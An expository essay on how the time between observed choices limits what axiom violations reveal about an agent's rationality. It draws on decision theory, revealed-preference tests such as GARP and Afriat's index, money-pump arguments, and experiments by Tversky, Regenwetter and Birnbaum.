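# Judging an agent's rationality from its behaviour: how the length of observation limits the verdict

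## Preferences, choices and what the axioms of rationality test

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences and beliefs should fit together and how they lead to choices. Its best-known results rest on axioms, which are conditions that a rational agent's preferences have to meet. Economists, psychologists and philosophers all use these axioms to judge how real people behave, but the axioms are about preferences, and an observer can see only choices. An agent makes choices one after another, so some time passes between the first and the last of the choices being compared. This period is the observation window, and its length affects how much an inconsistency proves.

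Suppose a vendor offers a passer-by an ice cream and she refuses, then accepts when he repeats the offer a second later. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses this case in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and counts the reversal as evidence that her preferences are incoherent. Most people would agree. If the offers were a year apart, hardly anyone would think her irrational, even though her choices would be the same. The short gap supports the charge of irrationality, and that support has mostly gone after a year. This raises the questions of why the short gap matters and how quickly the support weakens as the observation window grows.

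### Preference, belief and utility

A preference is a comparison between options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent who prefers A to B considers A more desirable, or more worth choosing. She may instead be indifferent between them. A belief is about how things are, and decision theorists usually express its strength as a probability. For example, a hiker might be 70% confident that it will rain.

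An option's utility is a number that represents its place in the agent's ordering. If a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Theorists use lotteries to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. They set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then find the probability at which she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a ticket that wins a trip to Cardiff with that probability and otherwise sends her to Amsterdam. If that probability is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. A lottery's expected utility is a sum like this one, with each prize's utility weighted by its probability.

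Almost every choice depends on both beliefs and preferences, which makes choices hard to interpret. For example, a person might choose between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. If she picks heads, she presumably thinks heads is more likely, provided she values the prize equally either way. If she picks tails the next day, she may have changed her mind about the coin but still want the same thing.

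### Four axioms about a single moment

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Faced with a week in Bangkok and a new bicycle, she can rank them or call it a tie.
- Transitivity: if she likes tea at least as well as coffee, and coffee at least as well as water, she likes tea at least as well as water.
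- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B in her eyes. The three-in-four chance of Cardiff was such a lottery.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse their order. If she likes tea at least as well as coffee, she likes a coin toss between tea and water at least as well as a coin toss between coffee and water.

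If her preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ pₖu(Oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

People dispute the axioms themselves. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people living to sixty. Independence has a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais, in which one of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever happens, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second choice, one option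 pays $2,400 on 34 tickets, the other pays $2,500 on 33 of those 34, and the remaining 66 tickets pay nothing under either. Many people take the sure money in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second. But the two choices differ only in what those 66 tickets pay, and within each choice they pay the same under both options. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the sure money in the first choice to prefer the $2,400 option in the second.

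Exposing that pattern took two choices, because a single choice between two options cannot show a violation of independence. Showing a violation of transitivity takes at least three pairwise choices. An axiom violation is a set of choices that no single preference ordering meeting the axioms could produce, so an experimenter looking for one has to gather choices over time and then compare them as if the agent had made them all at once.

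Nothing in the axioms licenses that last step. They describe an agent's preferences, in the encyclopedia's words, "at a particular point in time". *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* presses the point further. The outcomes in the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework exclude one another, so the agent receives only one of them, and most of the preferences that the axioms describe stay hypothetical. Once she has received an outcome, her preferences over the others are free to change: someone who has just won a million dollars will probably care less about the next prize. Nor, Ngo adds, does any coherence theorem require an agent to keep the same utility function over time. (Ngo also has a more radical argument, on which no series of choices need ever count as incoherent if what an agent cares about is the whole history of the world.)

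In the ice-cream case, the passer-by's first choice did not change her situation. She refused, so she had eaten nothing and owned nothing new when the second offer came. If she had accepted the first offer and refused the second, nobody would have been puzzled, because she would already have had an ice cream.

Testing rationality by behaviour therefore requires assuming that preferences and beliefs stayed fixed from the first choice to the last. Without that assumption, choosing tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday is not inconsistent, because the agent's preference may have changed. The assumption can seldom be tested alone. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) discusses experiments that compare what people choose with how highly they value the same options, and treats every test of stable preferences in them as a joint test of stability and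 some further assumptions. In the simplest version, preferences are stable and random noise affects both tasks identically, so an option should come out ahead equally often in both. If it does not, at least one of the two assumptions is false, but the mismatch alone does not show which.

### Revealed preference and a worked violation

Economists have the most developed method for testing rationality from choices alone. It goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to infer preferences from purchases. A consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the one she bought (Demuynck and Hjertstrand 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Some economists go further and treat preference as nothing more than choice. Preferences are then automatically complete, because the agent always ends up choosing something. Most philosophers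 take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which makes a purchase fallible evidence of a preference.

Suppose an agent buys only apples and pears. On her first trip, an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and she buys four apples and one pear. On her second trip, the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four pears. On both trips she buys mostly the more expensive fruit. The table gives the cost of each basket on each trip.

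| | 4 apples, 1 pear | 1 apple, 4 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Trip 1: apple 2, pear 1 | 9 (bought) | 6 |
| Trip 2: apple 1, pear 2 | 6 | 9 (bought) |

On the first trip she could have bought the pear basket and had 3 left over for more fruit, but she chose the apple basket. If more fruit is always better for her, the apple basket must have a strictly higher utility than the pear basket. By the same reasoning, her choice on the second trip means the pear basket must have a strictly higher utility than the apple basket, so no utility function can fit both choices.

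Someone who declines an ice cream and then takes one might be indifferent, and indifference permits either choice. But indifference cannot explain the fruit choices, because each time the agent turned down the other basket plus the unspent 3.

The test for such patterns is GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it as the absence of cycles in which the agent bought each basket when she could have afforded the next one, and bought the last when the first was strictly cheaper. The fruit purchases form a cycle of length two. Anyone with a stable utility function, for whom more is better, satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse, that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises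 it. To rationalise a record is to find preferences and beliefs under which every choice in it was rational. The condition that more is better cannot be dropped, since an agent indifferent between all baskets could have produced any record.

GARP permits some behaviour that one might expect it to forbid. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, describe a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when each costs 1, and two units of each when each costs 2. She buys more when prices are higher, and could have bought the same goods for less by swapping the two purchases. Yet she satisfies GARP. The larger bundle would have cost 4 on the first occasion, when she spent only 2, so her choice then doesn't show that she preferred the smaller one. She may have bought more the second time because the goods are festive food and it was the festive season. How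 much she spends can therefore vary from one date to another without violating GARP, as long as her ranking of the bundles stays the same.

Passing the test can also mean very little. The usual check, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain, is to ask how often a consumer would fail if she picked at random among the baskets that use up her budget. For the two fruit trips, with 9 to spend on each and fractions of a fruit allowed, the budget lines cross at three apples and three pears. A violation requires more than three apples on the first trip and more than three pears on the second. A random shopper would do each a third of the time and both one time in nine, so eight out of nine random shoppers would look rational. The obvious remedy is to collect more purchases, but outside a laboratory that usually takes more time, which also gives the shopper's tastes longer to change.

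### How large is the violation?

GARP tests only whether a record fails, but economists often want to know how badly it fails. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) describes it as follows. The agent's spending on each trip is multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1, and a purchase reveals a preference over another basket only if this reduced sum would still have covered that basket. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the violation disappears. In the fruit example, the cycle persists as long as 9e exceeds 6, so it disappears when e falls to 2/3. The index is therefore 2/3, as if the agent had thrown away a third of her budget.

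Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use a different measure. To put a price on the inconsistency, they imagine a trader who does the opposite of the agent, buying the pear basket on the first trip and the apple basket on the second, for 6 each time. The trader sells her the basket she wants on each trip for 9. The profit is 3 + 3 = 6, and the agent's total spending is 18, so the money pump index is 6/18, or one third. Whether being open to such exploitation is what makes a person irrational is a separate question.

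In this example both measures indicate a loss of a third of the money, but only because the purchases mirror each other. Suppose that on the second trip an apple costs 1 and a pear 1.10, with the baskets unchanged. The agent then pays 5.40 for the pear basket when the apple basket would have cost 5.10. Afriat's index rises to 5.10/5.40, about 0.94, which suggests a waste of under 6%. The money pump index falls only to 3.30/14.40, about 0.23. Echenique and colleagues explain that Afriat's index depends on the weakest link in the cycle, while theirs adds up all the links.

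Neither formula takes dates into account, so the original example scores 2/3 and 6/18 whether the trips were a day or ten years apart, and whichever came first. Crawford and Pless acknowledge the ambiguity. A GARP violation is equally consistent with a shopper who had steady preferences but spent her money badly and with one who spent perfectly each time but whose preferences changed in between. They adopt the first reading because wasted money can be calculated from prices and quantities, while a change in preferences cannot be observed at all. That is a good reason to report the index, but it does not settle whether the agent in the example wasted a third of her money or came to prefer pears.

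### Demands at a time and demands across time

Philosophers call a requirement of rationality synchronic if it applies to an agent's attitudes at one time, and diachronic if it applies to how her attitudes at different times fit together. The four axioms are synchronic. An agent who at noon strictly prefers tea to coffee and also coffee to tea violates them, whatever she thought at eleven. Time consistency, which means carrying out an earlier plan unless new information gives a reason to revise it, would be a diachronic requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the norms for belief in the same way. At any one time, a person's probabilities for rain and for no rain should add up to one. How those probabilities should change from one day to the next is a separate and more contested question.

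An agent can be rational at the time of a choice but not over a longer period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes Ulysses this way. He wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has himself tied to the mast. The choice is wise given what he wants and expects at that moment. Over the whole voyage, though, he does worse than a man who could have listened untied and sailed on.

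In the ice-cream example, a critic who calls the passer-by irrational for reversing her choice within a second needs only a synchronic requirement and the assumptions that nothing relevant changed in that second and that she was not indifferent. Over a year, it is no longer believable that nothing relevant changed. The critic then has to show that the passer-by's preferences and beliefs stayed the same, or defend a diachronic requirement that she broke, perhaps one against letting tastes drift for no reason. Such a requirement would be much stronger than any of the four axioms.

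Three kinds of change can make the premise false. Her preferences may have changed, so that she ranks fully described outcomes differently; she may simply have come to like ice cream. She may have received new information, such as that this vendor uses none of the nuts she is allergic to. Or the probabilities themselves may have changed. If the vendor has replaced a freezer that kept breaking down, for example, a cone is now less likely to make her ill. All of these changes take time, so they are very unlikely to happen within one second.

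## Why inconsistent choices made close together are strong evidence

To weigh an inconsistency, an observer has to compare how probable the choices would be if the agent were rational with how probable they would be if it were irrational. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the choices are not evidence either way. A small model with illustrative numbers makes the argument about time precise.

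### One cycle in three choices

Suppose an experimenter offers a woman tea or coffee, then coffee or water, then tea or water, all within a minute and before she drinks anything. Each choice can go two ways, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them fit some ranking of the drinks. The other two are cycles, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. If she picks at random, all eight patterns are equally likely, so she has a 1/4 chance of producing a cycle.

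Suppose instead that she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, but each time has a small probability e of choosing against that ranking, perhaps by pointing at the wrong cup. She produces the cycle just described if she errs only between tea and water, which has probability e(1 − e)². She produces the reverse cycle if she chooses correctly between tea and water but errs in the other two choices, which has probability e²(1 − e). These probabilities add up to e(1 − e). If e is 0.02, she cycles about 2% of the time. The random chooser cycles 25% of the time, so a cycle is about 12.8 times as probable from the random chooser as from her (0.25/0.0196).

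How far this should move the observer depends on what he believed beforehand. If he thought there was a 10% chance that she was choosing at random, the odds were 1 to 9. One cycle changes them to 12.8 to 9, a probability of 59%. A second, independent cycle, say among three kinds of fruit, raises it to 95%. A single cycle is therefore strong evidence, but it still leaves about a 40% chance that she has a ranking and slipped. A set of choices without a cycle lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%, because random choosers also avoid a cycle three times out of four.

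The ratio also depends on her error rate. If she errs 10% of the time instead of 2%, the ratio falls to 2.8, and one cycle raises the observer's probability only from 10% to 24%.

### How the ratio falls with time

So far we have assumed that the woman's ranking stays the same, which is plausible over a single minute. Now suppose that years pass between choices, and her tastes change so much that her ranking before each choice is a fresh random draw, with every ranking equally likely. Her preferences are coherent at every moment, but each choice can go either way with probability 1/2, so she cycles with probability 1/4, the same as someone choosing at random. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the cycle is no evidence that she is irrational.

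Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the simplest to calculate is a repeated pair, as in the ice-cream example. The experimenter offers tea or coffee and later offers the same choice again. A random chooser reverses half the time. If the woman's preference has stayed the same, she reverses only by making exactly one error, which has probability 2e(1 − e), or 3.9%. The ratio is again 12.8. But if her preference has flipped in the meantime with probability q, she reverses with probability 0.039(1 − q) + 0.961q. When q is 25%, she reverses 27% of the time, and the ratio is only 1.9.

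For example, suppose her preference has a 2% chance of flipping each month. After t months, the probability that it is the opposite of her original preference is (1 − 0.96ᵗ)/2, which accounts for the chance that it flips back. The last column of the table again assumes a 10% prior probability that she chooses at random.

| Time between the two choices | Chance that her preference has flipped | Likelihood ratio of a reversal | Probability that she chooses at random |
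|---|---|---|---|
| One second | almost 0 | 12.8 | 59% |
| 1 month | 2% | 8.7 | 49% |
| 6 months | 11% | 3.6 | 29% |
| 17 months | 25% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 5 years | 46% | 1.1 | 11% |

Whether two choices count as close together depends on how fast the preference changes. What someone wants for lunch may change within an hour of eating, so even an afternoon is a long time between choices about lunch. A dislike of aniseed may last for decades, so a reversal after a year would still be surprising.

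A settled cyclic preference is an exception to the decay. Suppose the woman really does prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and goes on doing so. With an error rate of 2%, she cycles about 94% of the time, while someone whose ranking is redrawn before every choice cycles 25% of the time. Each cycle favours a settled cyclic preference over changing tastes by a ratio of about 3.8, however many years the record covers, and three cycles in three attempts give a ratio of about 53. If the cycle runs in the same direction each time, each repeat gives a ratio of about 7.5, because changing tastes would produce that particular cycle only one time in eight. A single set of choices without a cycle lowers the odds of a settled cyclic preference by a factor of about 13.

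A long record can support a charge of irrationality if the same cycle of choices keeps recurring. The observer still has to check that the cycle isn't explained by circumstances that recur with it. If he always asks the agent to choose between tea and water in the evening, when she avoids caffeine, she will repeat the cycle indefinitely even though her preferences are sensible.

### The money pump

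The calculation assumes that a cyclic preference is a fault. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her with the same goods and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

An academic is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the difference in pay is now large. Her dean, who knows her preferences, charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and a third $20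 to swap that for the full professorship. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

The agent's loss can be in anything she would rather have more of, not only money. Gustafsson points out that a person who does not care about money can give it away without being irrational.

An obvious reply is that she should have seen it coming. If she did not know which offers would follow, the dean merely exploited his better information, which proves nothing about her preferences. So suppose she knows the whole sequence in advance, and, to keep things simple, that only the last swap costs $20. She can then work backwards from the end:

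1. At the last offer she would hold the associate professorship. She would pay $20 to swap it for the full one, which she prefers even at that price.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with the full professorship less $20. She likes the assistant professorship better than that, so she would refuse the second offer and keep it.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with the assistant professorship. She prefers it to the full one, so she accepts.

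She makes one free trade and stops, and the dean gets nothing. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard pump. He answers with a different sequence of offers, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump.

The academic again starts with the full professorship. The dean first offers to let her keep it for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, for the assistant professorship. The offers stop once she accepts one, and if she refuses all three she keeps the full professorship without paying. She works backwards as before. At the last offer, she would take the assistant professorship. At the second, she would take the associate professorship because she prefers it to the assistant one she would otherwise end up with. Refusing the first offer would therefore make her an associate professor. She would rather pay $20 and be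 a full professor, so she pays at once for something she already had. If a small, equal improvement to all the posts would leave her preferences unchanged, a longer version of the scheme can extract any sum, and Gustafsson describes one that costs over $1,000,000.

This sequence also avoids a technical weakness in an earlier repair, in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent turns down. That repair works only if the agent trusts herself to choose rationally even after she has made an irrational choice, which is a strong assumption. In the upfront version, every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the sequence, so she only has to trust herself at points she could reach without a mistake.

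One may object that paying the $20 was sensible, given what she expected herself to do later. Gustafsson agrees. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he criticises the structure of her preferences, because the cycle prevents her from relying on herself to refuse all three offers. She could also try to escape the money pump by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan, but at the last offer she would have to turn down a post she prefers to the one she holds. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that the rational choice at any point depends only on what she can still reach from there. The money pump fails for anyone who rejects that assumption because they think an earlier plan can itself give her a reason to act.

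Every version of the money-pump argument works only if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the sequence of offers, as Gustafsson explicitly assumes. This is a harmless simplification for three offers in one meeting, but a substantial assumption over fifteen years. An academic might move to the better-paid assistant post when she has small children, pay for the more prestigious associate post once they are at school, and pay again for the full professorship when the mortgage is paid off. She has paid the same $60 and is back where she started. But each payment got her a post she preferred at the time, and she may never have had cyclic preferences.

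Most people seem to accept transitivity even without the threat of exploitation. In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow and then chose between lotteries. The experimenters showed them any conflicts and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Participants adopted the standard axioms 85% of the time and rules stating the opposite only 10% of the time, and they were more willing to revise a choice that broke a standard axiom than one that broke an opposite rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data axiom by axiom in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026). They found this greater willingness to revise for transitivity and for the principle that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice, and a new experiment with 451 people confirmed it for the latter, with smaller effects.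 They found no such effect for independence or three other axioms, and suggest that people may fail to notice violations of the more complicated ones. For transitivity, at least, this favours the idea that people who cycle within one session have usually made a slip rather than expressed a cyclic preference they would defend.

### Tests in a single sitting

Economists have run many experiments in which subjects make all their choices within a few minutes. They generally test whether the choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and score them on Afriat's index, where 1 is perfect consistency.

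In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested 31 second-graders aged about seven, 42 sixth-graders aged about eleven and 55 undergraduates. Each received an eleven-page packet, with each page listing three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. On each page, they had to wait 30 seconds before circling the combination they liked best. They later went through the packet again and could change their answers. At the end the experimenters picked one page, and everyone took home what they had circled on it.

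Paying for only one page, chosen at random, avoids a problem in earlier work. In a 1973 study, Battalio and colleagues periodically changed the prices in a psychiatric hospital's shop and recorded what the patients bought. Between 5% and 50% of the patients violated the axioms, depending on the allowance for recording errors. But Harbaugh and colleagues point out that the patients' preferences may have changed between purchases. In their own experiment, the whole procedure took about nine minutes, and the children made all eleven decisions before eating anything, so fullness from one choice could not affect the next.

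For comparison, the experimenters simulated 10,000 random choosers who picked each combination on a page with equal probability. They simulated another 10,000 who picked each combination as often as the real participants had. This second benchmark is harder to beat because it reflects which options people generally like.

| | Average number of violations (of 11) | Afriat's index | Share with no violations |
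|---|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Age 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random, weighted by real choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the seven-year-olds were far more consistent than chance. A clean record was 13 times as common among them as among the weighted random choosers, but a record with at least one violation was only 1.3 times as common among the random choosers (98% against 74%). In the three-drink example, one cycle was strong evidence because a careful chooser had so few opportunities to slip. Eleven pages give many more opportunities, and a single slip can produce a violation. The size of the failure is therefore more informative than whether there was one. *Testing for Rationality* (Dean, 2015) observes that people almost always fail such tests in real data, and that rejecting everyone who fails would tell us little about them.

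A perfect score can be misleading too. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics graduate students and staff as their adult comparison group, but these participants knew the theory and were anxious not to look irrational. Most chose options at the extreme ends of the lists, knowing this would guarantee a pass, and gave less thought to whether they wanted the crisps.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied the method to a much larger and more varied group: 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. On one line, for example, they could have 20 blue points and 41 red ones, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then picked one of the two accounts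 with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. Participants learned nothing about these draws until the end, when the computer picked one round and paid them 25 euro cents for each point earned in it. The design therefore shortened the observation period and also kept information fixed, since nobody could learn from a win or a loss between rounds.

Participants' average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, as if they had wasted about 12% of their budgets. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, whose average was 0.659. All of the random choosers violated GARP, while 22.8% of the participants never did. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the random choosers, so a participant was roughly ten times as likely to score that high.

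Dean, though, calls random choice a relatively weak hypothesis to test against. Beating it shows that people pursued something with some regularity, but not necessarily that they pursued it well. Someone who put every point into the blue account on every line would satisfy GARP perfectly. Yet whenever blue was the more expensive account, she could have had more points at the same odds by putting everything into red. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and tested the combined record. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

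### From a short test to a person's life

Choi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such a test reveals a general ability to make good decisions, so they compared the scores with household wealth, which results from many decisions over many years. Their main analysis covered 517 households. It used the score of the person most involved in the family's finances and controlled for income, education, occupation and family structure. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, and the figure ranged from 15% to 19% across their specifications. It changed little when they added measures of past income, attitudes to risk and other possible explanations. The association was significant only at the 10% level when they used a related index devised by Hal Varian.

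If this is right, a test that avoids the problem of changing preferences could still be informative about behaviour over decades. But the link with wealth is a correlation, and the scores themselves are unsteady. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, split the Dutch participants' choices into halves and scored each half separately. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, was only 0.50 for Afriat's index and 0.16 for an index based on the largest number of choices that fit together. This is a good reason not to call a particular person irrational on the basis of 25 choices, but it is no reason to dismiss the link with wealth, because noise of this kind usually hides a correlation rather than creating one.

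Nitsch and colleagues also tested 97 people again after about five months, and the reliability of their scores was 0.51, much the same as between two tests on one day. Each score compares only choices made in the same session, so even a complete change in preferences over the five months would not have affected it. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to how similar people's scores are. Most people score well, so small fluctuations are enough to change their ranking.

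In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared short and long windows directly. They invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 investment decisions much like the Dutch ones, and combined the results with two years of the same people's meat and vegetable purchases. Average scores on Afriat's index were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one did not predict their score in the other.

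The averages were similar, but the experiment and the supermarket also differed in how many people passed a stricter test. For each person, Chen and colleagues kept the budgets fixed, shuffled how she had divided her spending across them 10,000 times, and checked whether her actual choices scored better than at least 95% of the shuffled versions. Someone who always buys about the same mix will score well however one shuffles her choices, so a high score isn't enough to pass. In the experiment 77% of people passed, compared with 23% in the supermarket.

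A second experiment suggests that the two-year gap does not explain the whole drop. Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks in one sitting, which left little time for their tastes to change. On the same test, 86% passed for investments and 79% for sharing money with a stranger, but only 44% passed for dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes.

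## Errors, near-ties and changes of mind within a single experiment

Tastes have little time to change within a single session, yet people who answer the same question twice within an hour often give different answers. Some make a choice error, choosing against their own preference at that moment. Others are close to indifferent, change their minds partway through, or vary their answers on purpose. An experimenter who finds a cycle has to account for all of these possibilities before concluding that the person's preferences are cyclic.

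### Tversky's gambles

The best-known attempt to produce cyclic preferences is an experiment in the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
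| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small difference between neighbouring discs and take the larger prize. He expected the same people to take the better chance when choosing between gambles a and e, whose discs clearly differ. Anyone who chooses this way prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

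Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time.

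None of these figures is 0% or 100%, and Tversky did not expect them to be. He thought that people's evaluations fluctuate from moment to moment, so he defined preferring x to y as choosing x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated this condition, five of them significantly by his test, and every violation was in the direction he had predicted.

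These percentages combine answers from sessions up to four weeks apart. A participant's choices between a and b in the first week count alongside her choices between a and e in the last, so the percentages can form a cycle even if her choices formed no cycle in any one session.

### A mixture of transitive rankings

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate the problem with the example of a graduate student who meets her advisor three times a week. Each time he offers her two of three places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she is simply choosing whichever place is closer to where she has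 just taught. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and near the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when her choices are combined across days.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore treat each choice as a draw from a mixture of transitive rankings. At every moment the person has some ranking without cycles, but she may have a different one by the next question. Whatever the mixture, her choice probabilities have to satisfy the triangle inequality:

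P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Suppose someone's ranking varies but is always transitive, and she prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time. She has both preferences at least 80% of the time, and whenever she does, she also prefers x to z. She must therefore choose x over z at least 80% of the time. The second advisor does so only 70% of the time, which gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. This is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings fits his choices, yet he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity because all three of his percentages are above one half. The first advisor's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit, but those choices violate weak stochastic transitivity because x is chosen over z only a third of the time.

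The participant described above chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%. The first two proportions minus the third come to 1.15, which is 0.15 over the limit, and the same participant broke five other triangle inequalities. But the excess amounts to only three choices out of the 60 involved, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that someone whose preferences fitted the mixture model could depart from it this far by chance about a third of the time. Tversky had picked his eight participants out of 18 because they looked intransitive. Six of them broke at least one inequality, but only one departed significantly from the model.

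Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. In a single session, each student made about 800 choices across three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Only two of the 54 records violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. About that many false alarms would be expected at a 5% significance level.

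This is good evidence against widespread cyclic preferences of the kind Tversky described, but passing the test is not much evidence of rationality. Someone who answers every question by tossing a coin also passes, because 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is only 1/2. The mixture model lets a person's ranking change between any two questions, even ones seconds apart. It therefore drops the assumption that preferences stay the same for a few minutes, which is the assumption that made a short observation window informative.

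### Separating errors from changes of mind

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that there is little evidence for the intransitivity Tversky reported, but objects to the method. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) points out that percentages don't show which answers a person gave together. Two people could each answer 100 blocks of questions, with the three choices among A, B and C appearing once in every block. The first always has a transitive ranking, but she switches among three different ones, as the advisor did. The second has a cyclic preference in every block. He prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 blocks, and the exact reverse in the other 34. Both people choose A over B about 66% of the time, B over C about 66% and A over C about 33%. These percentages satisfy the triangle inequality, although the second person is never transitive.

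To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the answers from each block together. Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses the answers this way and also estimates how often people answer in error. The experimenter asks each question twice within a short block, with other questions in between. Birnbaum assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block but may change between blocks, and that each answer has probability e of being an error. As in the earlier tea-or-coffee example, two different answers within a block then mean exactly one error. If people contradict themselves in 18% of blocks, e must be 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

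Suppose someone truly prefers X to Y in 60% of blocks and Y to X in the other 40%, and her answers have an error rate of 10%. The table shows how often she gives each pair of answers.

| Answers in a block | While she prefers X | While she prefers Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X both times | 48.6% | 0.4% | 49% |
| One of each | 10.8% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Y both times | 0.6% | 32.4% | 33% |

The experimenter sees only the last column, but can work out from it both the error rate, e, and the share of blocks in which she prefers X, p. She contradicts herself in 18% of blocks, which gives an e of 10%. The difference between 49% and 33% equals (2p − 1)(1 − 2e), so p is 60%. Overall she chooses X 58% of the time. If she had drawn a new preference before every answer, with a 58% chance of preferring X, she would have contradicted herself in 49% of blocks instead of 18%.

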